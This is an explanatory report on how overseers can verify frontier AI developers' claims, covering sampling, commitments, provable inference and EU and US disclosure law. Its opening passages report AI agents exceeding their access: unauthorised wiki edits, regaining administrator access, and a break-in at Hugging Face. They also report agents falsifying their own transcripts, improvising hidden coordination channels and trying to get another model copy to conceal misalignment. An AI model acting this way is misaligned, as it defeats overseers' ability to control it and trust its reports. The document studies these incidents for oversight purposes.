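People with no access to OpenAI soon found evidence of a broader pattern. In late August, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open web for signs of unauthorised agent activity. Their group found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language wiki for programmers and traced them to OpenAI agents. The Next Web relays a Reuters report that the activity dated back to May and that OpenAI had known about it for weeks without disclosing it. Fortune (2026) reported activity on other sites, including a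 chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the causes. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. It believes that training agents to work together through an official tool also led them to improvise their own channels. Impossible tasks also played a part. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

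That is good evidence that unsolvable tasks contributed, but it does not show how much. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and agents may well spend longer on tasks they cannot solve. An investigator could separate the two effects by running the model on solvable tasks that take just as long. They could also test OpenAI's theory about collaboration by removing that part of the training and checking whether agents still improvised channels.

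The evidence for the remedies is also hard to judge from outside. OpenAI reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when a model runs with the instructions and software used in its public products. This is encouraging for customers, but the incident happened in research tests, which run without some of these protections. For those tests, OpenAI has to rely mainly on better containment and monitoring, and on changes to training. It plans all of these, but the investigators could not assess whether they would work.

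None of the seven questions was about the staff who let the evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and says it is reviewing its procedures. To judge that review, an outsider would need to interview the people who handled the alert and find out what they knew.

These gaps became more important when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its next major release, eight days after the two reports. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. According to OpenAI, this model belonged to the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The outside investigation covered nothing after 13 July. An overseer deciding whether to delay Astra's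 release would have wanted someone outside OpenAI to check whether its training had also rewarded the behaviour seen in July.

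## Checking that the information is true and complete

OpenAI says that the model behind the intrusion of 19 July 2026 had different post-training from GPT-6 Astra. An overseer who relied on that statement when deciding whether to delay Astra would have needed to check whether it was true, whether OpenAI had left out records that would change its meaning, and whether the Astra that outsiders tested was the same model that customers received.

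An employee may be able to confirm a statement without knowing what is missing from a file. A cryptographic proof can show which model wrote an answer, but not how the company trained that model.

| Method | Is the statement true? | Is the record complete? | Is it the same model? | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written assurances | If the developer is honest and well informed | Partly, through catch-all questions | Only on the developer's word | Staff time |
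| Comparing sources | Where the sources overlap | Partly | Rarely | Low if the sources are public |
| Random checks | If false records are common | Only against an independent list | If the checks cover real answers | Depends on each check |
| Commitments | No | They expose later changes | They fix which model the developer means | Almost nothing |
| Provable inference | For individual answers | No | Yes | Roughly 40 to 95 times the original computation |
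| Secure computing environments | For the software that ran | No | On the servers covered | Suitable chips and inspected software |
| Compute accounting | Partly | For large uses of computing power | No | Much of the equipment does not exist yet |

### Written assurances

The assurance checklist that METR used for GPT-5 is the simplest of these methods. METR used a similar checklist when it examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to sabotage the company or its customers. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the questions, but METR could not publish the answers.

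The checklist has ten assumptions, and Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide dangerous abilities, and another was that the model had never underperformed on purpose during training, as far as the company had observed. A catch-all item covered any other information researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities might be.

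METR also tried to check the answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, since an employee might notice a mistake. It then got permission to interview staff who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the checklist.

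At least one answer turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic had replied that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring.

The correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate its own answer. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many claims, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. For example, several items concern what the company knows or has observed, so a company that avoids looking can truthfully confirm them. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for effective compute, a measure of how much computation a model's performance would have required with a fixed set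 of algorithms. Those figures helped to rule out a dramatic jump in capability. Because the answers stayed private, former employees could not contradict them.

Interviewing more employees would make false answers easier to detect. Suppose one in five of the relevant employees knows that an answer is false and would admit it. One interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 20% chance of exposing the problem, and ten interviews have an 89% chance. Volunteers are not a random sample, however, and a dishonest company could discourage the employees who would admit the problem from volunteering.

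METR still relied on assurances in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, basing many of its robustness checks on specific statements by OpenAI. But even an honest developer may not know the answers an evaluator needs. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had sometimes tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR (2026) warned in June that further training might simply make models better at evading the monitoring system. In METR's view, an ordinary pre-release test cannot check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

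### Comparing sources

An overseer can also compare a developer's claim with evidence the developer does not control. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In its May review of the section on automated research, METR also counted the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field as evidence.

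This evidence is very easy to collect, but it arrives after release and is much better for detecting some risks than others. Thousands of customers would probably notice if a model could suddenly do a scientist's job, but not if it were quietly weakening safety research inside Anthropic. For a model that only employees use, there may be no public evidence.

A reviewer can also check a public document by comparing it with the full version. In the 2025 review, METR read both versions of the risk report and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that the rest of the report was intact. METR could not tell them whether Anthropic had left something out of the full version.

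Sources that look independent may have a common origin. If a system card and an outside evaluation both use the developer's figure for training compute, their agreement is not additional evidence that the figure is correct.

### Random checks of records

Sampling lets an overseer check a large collection of records without reading all of it. Suppose a developer holds 100,000 records of safety incidents and 1% of them are false. An overseer picks 300 at random and investigates each one. The chance of finding at least one false record is:

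1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%

If the developer removes the 1,000 false records before handing over the other 99,000, the overseer will find nothing wrong, whether it checks 300 records or all of them. The table shows how much the result depends on such details.

| Situation | Chance that 300 checks expose a problem |
|---|---|
| 1% of records are false | 95% |
| 1% are false, and an investigator recognises a false one half the time | 78% |
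| 0.1% are false | 26% |
| One record in 100,000 is false | 0.3% |
| The developer withholds the false 1% | 0% |
| The developer withholds the false 1%, but the overseer samples from an independent list of all records | 95% |

The last row differs because the overseer has an independent list. The overseer picks 300 entries from the list and asks for the record of each, so a missing record counts as a problem. METR's investigators did this at OpenAI when they picked messages from the agents' board and looked for the matching transcripts. Serial numbers can also work if software assigns them automatically and the developer cannot renumber the records later.

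The time required depends on how hard each record is to investigate. At one hour each, 300 checks would take one person about eight weeks. The developer must not learn which records the overseer will choose, or it could correct only those.

Sampling is good at detecting widespread falsification but very bad at finding one decisive document. A single failed test of a model due for release may matter more than 1,000 false entries in a routine log. An overseer should therefore demand every record that could by itself change a decision, and sample the rest.

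### Fixing a record in advance

A developer that knows an inspection is coming has time to edit its records. It can use a cryptographic commitment to show that it hasn't. When it creates a record, it runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string.

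The developer sends the string to the overseer and keeps the file. If the overseer later asks for the file, the overseer computes the string again and compares it with the original. The string reveals practically nothing about the contents if the developer first adds random data to the file. Without the random data, an outsider could guess a short record, such as "test failed", and check the guess by computing its string.

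A Merkle tree lets one string cover many records. The developer hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one string remains. With a million records, the developer can later prove that any one of them was in the collection by revealing that record and about 20 intermediate strings, while keeping the other records secret.

Committing to information before revealing it takes so few resources that developers could do it widely. For example, if a developer does not want to publish its risk thresholds before a test, it could commit to them beforehand and reveal them afterwards. It could then show that it had not changed a threshold after seeing the results.

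A commitment doesn't make a record true, though. Some of the agents in OpenAI's July incident falsified the results of commands in their own transcripts, and a commitment made afterwards would have been to the falsified version. A commitment also doesn't stop the developer from losing or deleting the file.

### Proving which model answered

A developer might be tempted to give evaluators a cautious model and sell customers a more useful one. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This prevents accidental mix-ups, but a developer could still deceive evaluators by putting the same identifier on two different models.

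Provable inference shows that a particular set of weights produced an answer. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype developed with researchers from institutions including EPFL and MIT. It uses a zkSNARK, a type of short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. The proof does not reveal secret inputs, which here are the model's weights.

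The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then answers a request and computes a proof that the committed model produced the answer. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the answer. An evaluator could collect proofs during testing, and an overseer could collect more after release. If both sets of proofs match the same commitment, the same model produced all the answers.

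Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with public weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Checking one proof takes about 20 seconds.

Two other systems appeared in the same month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one that proves a whole reply, including the random choice of words. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes one that proves only randomly chosen parts of the computation and is meant to avoid changing how the provider runs its model.

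| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the main test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
| What one proof covers | By default, one token after a window of 1,024 | Every token of a reply, in contexts of up to 16,384 | Random samples of the work behind a reply |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds for a proof with 153 samples |
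| Overhead | 72 to 94 times ordinary serving | 41 to 50 times its own serving software | No comparable figure |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB | About 8 MB |
| Protects secret weights | Yes | No | Designed to, but part of the security argument is unfinished |

Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg calculates that using it on a closed model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs. At public GPU prices, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

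FlashProve and Sable both replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. AI chips normally use rounded decimals, and the result can change slightly with the order in which a chip adds them up, which makes an exact proof difficult. According to Solberg, though, FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit original on the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable, the figure is 13.7%. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or some answers honestly produced with the original model would fail the check.

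Song avoids this problem by allowing small rounding differences in each sampled step, but this leaves room for cheating. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of checking by a factor of about 6.6.

Those numbers come from the same formula as the example with 300 records. If half of the work is bad, a single check misses it half the time, and 105 checks all miss it with probability 0.5¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be this small because the system derives its sample from the provider's own commitment, so a provider could prepare one commitment after another until it got a lucky sample. The system allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. It draws three groups of 105 to cover different kinds of work. If an outsider supplies the random numbers instead,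 153 samples are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

An overseer can check for model substitution by requiring proofs for only a random sample of answers. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests. If each proof reliably exposed a substitution, proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of catching it. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 chip could produce those proofs in about 47 minutes for requests of 1,024 tokens. The overseer would have to choose the answers after the provider had sent them.

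FlashProve's default check is too weak for this purpose because two models often choose the same next token. Solberg notes that an optional setting checks every token of a reply, though by a looser standard. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and it accepts replies that the provider cut short. Solberg developed a competing system, but the limitations are specific, and others can test for them because the code is public.

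The proofs are also only as reliable as the program that checks them. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A bug in that program shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false proof, though it might leak information about the weights.

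An overseer with better access can use a much more efficient method. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which another party can check with a fraction of the original computation. Song objects that the checker needs the weights, the full text and the random seed, which customers of a closed model never have. A government institute or embedded evaluator working on the developer's servers might have all three.

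All these methods identify a model but don't show whether it is safe. They also apply only to answers for which somebody asks for proof, so a developer could prove which model produced every answer it sells and still run a different model internally.

### Keeping both sides' secrets

Evaluators also have information to protect, but Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements mostly protect the developer. When an evaluator sends test questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them and may later train on them. Questions about cyberattacks may also contain information that a government wants to keep secret. Because of risks like these, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, and not on the fully private questions.

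Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep private and *R* the information it requires from the other, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

*P*ᴍ ∩ *R*ᴇ ≠ ∅ and *P*ᴇ ∩ *R*ᴍ ≠ ∅

The evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, and the developer wants to see the test questions, but each wants to protect what the other is asking for.

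A secure computing environment could protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. A chip with the right features records which software a server has loaded and signs that record with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature. The developer then sends encrypted weights, the evaluator sends encrypted questions, and the server decrypts them only inside the protected environment. The server then outputs the results that both sides agreed to release.

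Anthropic has worked with Pattern Labs on a related design, Confidential Inference, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can decrypt the data. It is mainly for protecting customers' data and the weights of Claude models, but the same features could help an evaluator.

The approach requires trust in the chip's manufacturer because, as Song points out, the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware. Song adds that it also depends on whether an attacker can infer secrets from physical signs such as timing. The evaluation must run on particular chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Somebody still has to inspect the software, because a valid signature proves only which program ran, not that it was well designed.

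Deciding in advance what may leave the environment works well for a fixed test with a single score, but less well for an investigation in which each question depends on the last result. Bucknall and colleagues see a similar limit with training data. Checking whether a particular item is present may settle a copyright question, but an evaluator looking for unknown harmful content needs to explore the data more freely.

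### Accounting for computing power

A developer could pass every check described so far and still train a model it never disclosed. Training a leading model takes a lot of computing power, so an overseer can look for use of computing power that the declared projects don't explain.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, base their proposal on checking that what states declare is true and complete. They consider states that might try hard to hide violations, and projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that each declared project is what the state claims and follows the rules. They would also have to show that known data centres are doing no undeclared work and that there are no hidden data centres.

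For compute accounting, the inspectors receive a list of projects along with their code, data and results. They rerun random portions on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. They then add up the computing power that all the projects should have needed and compare the total with an estimate from power meters and other sensors. A large difference suggests undeclared work.

The margin of error matters more as data centres grow. A site with 100,000 chips provides 9 million chip-days in 90 days. If the estimate could be wrong by 5%, up to 450,000 chip-days could go unexplained. That is enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole period, which is the scale of project the inspectors are looking for. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same margin would leave the use of at most 500 chips unexplained.

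A developer could also declare deliberately wasteful code and use the spare capacity for something else. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently each project ought to run, and working this out is an open research problem. They also need ways to recognise code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

Since any one method might fail, Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of verification:

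- security features inside AI chips, which can log what the chips do
- network taps, which intercept data moving between chips
- sensors outside the chips, used for compute accounting
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

In principle, a full version of each layer could verify compliance without the others. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation and the failures were independent, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. Real failures would probably not be independent. For example, a project with a few loyal participants could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes, and both kinds of external device depend on trusted computers to analyse their data.

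Baker and colleagues based their proposal on published research and 18 expert interviews. They found a plausible way around each technical obstacle, but expected that the chip features, taps and sensors would remain easy to circumvent unless substantial further research was done. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner. Baker and colleagues also warned that a powerful inspection system could expose secrets and concentrate power, and suggested limiting it to large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

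A regulator inspecting a company in its own country has an easier task than a state inspecting a rival, if the law lets the regulator enter the building and question staff. The regulator also needs a way to respond if the company simply refuses. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that the rules could make the refusal itself a violation.

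## What the law makes developers disclose, and to whom

An overseer can do little when a developer refuses a voluntary request for information, because the refusal breaks no rule. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require developers to disclose some of this information. These laws differ mainly in what the recipient can do with it. The EU's AI Office can act against a model it considers dangerous, up to ordering its withdrawal from the market. California's emergency services agency receives some similar reports but can't order a developer to change anything.

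| Regime | What developers disclose | To whom | When | Who checks it | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documents; risk assessment and reasons for release; serious incidents | AI Office; some summaries to the public | Risk assessment by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days; other documents on request | AI Office and experts it appoints | Demand more, test the model, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, impose fines |
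| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model; risks from internal use; critical incidents | Public; Office of Emergency Services | At release; every three months; incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | No routine check | Pass reports on; the Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety framework; report on each new model; safety incidents | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | At release; incidents within 72 hours | The new office | Publish yearly reports; the Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
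| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework; report on each new or modified model; audit results | Public, under the Act's publication rules | Before deployment; audits every year | An independent auditor | Approval of models is not among the main duties |
| White House accord | Audit findings | An independent committee of the company's board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | An auditor the company hires | The board can order changes; the government gains no new power |

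### What developers owe the EU

The AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It did not delay the rules for developers of general-purpose models, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026.

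*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the amended AI Act, requires developers to keep technical documents on how they trained and tested a model, and to give them to the AI Office on request. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content. Those that release a model under an open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from the technical documentation requirement, unless the model has systemic risk.

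Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act leaves most of the detail to the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, but it must still obey the Act and convince the AI Office that it complies by other adequate means.

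Under the Code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a developer sends the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The report has to include several things that public system cards often leave out:

- the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for the model would no longer hold
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test
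- the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had
- how the developer has used the model, including to build, oversee or test other models
- how it plans to develop the model over the next six months

The first item comes close to the question Mowshowitz asked about Anthropic's biology exercise, which was what result would have changed the company's mind. The samples let the AI Office read what a model did in a test instead of relying on the score. But five samples are too few to reliably find a rare problem. If a model cheats in 10% of the transcripts, five chosen at random have only a 41% chance of including one of those. The AI Office can ask for more samples and probably should.

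It gets the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public gets a shortened version only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may receive it on release day, too late to repeat a test before release. A developer that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, it sends an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model, but this can leave out the test results. The Office could therefore have the developer's conclusion three weeks before it sees the evidence.

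The developer also makes the release decision. The Code allows release only if the developer finds the risks acceptable under the criteria in its own safety framework. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the criteria or the decision.

### From a question to a withdrawal

The AI Office's powers come in three steps, and it can start with a written request for documents or other information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the request to state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. A developer may answer through lawyers but remains responsible for what the lawyers send.

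If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 outside experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may request access through an API (a connection that lets software query the model) or other technical means, including source code. That wording looks broad enough to cover white-box access, although it doesn't mention the weights.

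As the last step, the European Commission can use *Article 93* to require a developer to reduce a risk if the Office's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat the condition about an evaluation and requires only that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could order the withdrawal of a model it had never tested, though the developer would probably challenge that in court.

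These three articles contain no right to enter a developer's offices or interview its staff. The Office can ask how a company handled an alert, such as the one OpenAI's staff handled on 27 June, but the company writes the answer. The power to restrict and withdraw models also concerns the EU market, so it would not obviously let the Commission stop employees in San Francisco from using a model that no European customer has.

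The Office has so far mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and says more than 30 companies received them. Later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In September, before those requests, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of a recall "in extreme cases". Cornelißen considers it new for Brussels to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

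A shortage of staff may limit the Office more than the law does. Soares reports that it had 145 employees at the end of July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If both teams worked only on studying the answers from 30 companies, there would be between two and three people per company. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, since one Model Report could easily occupy several specialists for weeks.

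The Commission has also drafted rules that would give it more time to prepare a case. The AI Office would normally have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The extra time would help the Office punish violations it discovers late, but it would not help with decisions that have to be made before a release.

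### The American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

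A summary under SB 53 can be short. Unlike the EU's rules, the law doesn't require random samples or a detailed account of test methods, and it lets developers redact trade secrets. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the original text for five years, so an investigator can at least find out later what they removed.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This could deter an outright lie, but it probably would not cover Anthropic's August statement about the speed-up of its research, which was accurate but vague. Nobody in the state government has to check such statements routinely. The Attorney General can sue, but would first need some reason to doubt what the company had published.

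The fines are small for companies of this size. California's limit is $1 million per violation. In the EU, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach and drops that ban, which would have been the state's clearest ground for stopping a release. A specialised office in the Department of Financial Services will receive safety reports and publish its own report every year.

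Neither law requires an outside audit, but Illinois's SB 315 requires leading developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and Virginia are developing rules for AI auditing, a profession that barely exists, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

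The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of these measures, compares the new auditors to accounting firms, which have a reputation to lose. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen approved those accounts despite the risk of ruin, and Enron's investors learned about the problem too late. An overseer of AI could also learn about a problem too late.

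The auditors would mainly check whether a developer follows the law and its own safety protocols. They would catch a company that promised to test every model before internal use and then skipped a test. But a company that followed a weak protocol could still pass, so an overseer should read the developer's framework before relying on a clean audit.

### Incident reports

Developers report incidents through a separate channel with much shorter deadlines. In the EU, the Code sets these deadlines because the Act does not specify a number of days.

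| Regime | What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
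| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |

An incident report in Europe can begin with basic facts, such as dates, victims, the model involved and what the developer has done in response. The developer adds to it at least every four weeks and sends a final version, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. This timetable is realistic, given that OpenAI took five weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack to publish a detailed technical report.

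The Code's deadlines run from the day the developer first knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face on 19 or 20 July. A five-day deadline would therefore have fallen on 24 or 25 July, about two weeks after the agents first got in. A developer with better monitoring would have had to report sooner, so the rule does little to reward companies for watching their models closely. Counting from the event would be unfair to a company that could not have known. A regulator could instead ask in every case when the developer's systems first recorded a warning, and treat a long delay after it as a finding in itself.

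The law is also unclear about which incidents developers must report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A break-in that physically harms nobody doesn't fit this definition well, although the Code expressly names cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI filed no formal report on the later "RubyGems" incident, and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The AI Office knew about the case anyway and was in contact with OpenAI.

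The research exemption makes it unclear whether developers must report incidents involving unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks from a model's development, and the Code's duty to report incidents covers the model's entire life. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that developers had to report the Hugging Face attack but may not have to report future incidents. About 5% of the agents in that attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. If all of them had run on the unreleased research model, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the attack, even though the break-in at Hugging Face would have been the same.

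California's definition is narrower in a different way, because theft of weights or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception, but it is debatable whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe. California could therefore have received no report of an attack that worried overseers around the world.

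In Europe, a near miss can oblige a developer to update its Model Report, and the final report on a serious incident must include any related near misses the developer has found. But a near miss alone doesn't trigger the deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

### Reports on internal deployment

SB 53 is unusual in requiring reports on models that only a company's own staff use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Their published frameworks must also explain how they manage that risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

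The law addresses the right subject but doesn't specify most of what an overseer would need to restrict internal use, such as a model's permissions. A quarterly report could also arrive after the developer publicly announces the model, as could have happened with Mythos Preview. The emergency services agency could not impose a limit even if the summary alarmed its staff.

In Europe, the Model Report must cover internal use, including work on other models, and the AI Office could ask detailed questions about it. But the report is due only when a model goes on the market. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so no report on that model was ever due.

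The AI Office may learn earlier that a powerful model exists or is coming. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after the developer knows that it will. The notice gives the Office a reason to ask who is already using the model, but the research exemption could again give the developer grounds to refuse.

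### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what a formal report leaves out, without waiting for a deadline. The AI Office opened a secure channel for this at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of a company's management can use it anonymously, in any official EU language (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Office's other two channels, for general complaints and for companies that build on a developer's model, require users to identify themselves (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*).

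Anonymity is especially useful to someone in the United States, who may not be able to rely on European law for protection against retaliation. But if only four people knew about a failed test, the company could work out who reported it even without a name.

The Code also mentions a ban on retaliating against people who give information to "competent authorities", but only as one example of a healthy risk culture, not as a separate duty. The ban would not cover an employee who talked to an external evaluator such as METR.

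SB 53 gives firmer protection to a smaller group, employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Their employer may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors every quarter.

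An engineer who notices that somebody has switched off a monitoring system may not count as a safety employee, and a contractor would not. General employment law may still protect them if they report something illegal, but much of what worries overseers is legal, so this protection would often not apply. New York's amended Act has no whistleblower rules of its own. Extending California's protection to everyone who works on a model, including contractors, would put little burden on developers and cover the people most likely to see a problem first.

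### The White House accord

The US federal government has preferred agreements to laws. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with commitments to internal monitoring, technical controls, outside audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord is voluntary and "morally binding", and leaves room for later legislation.

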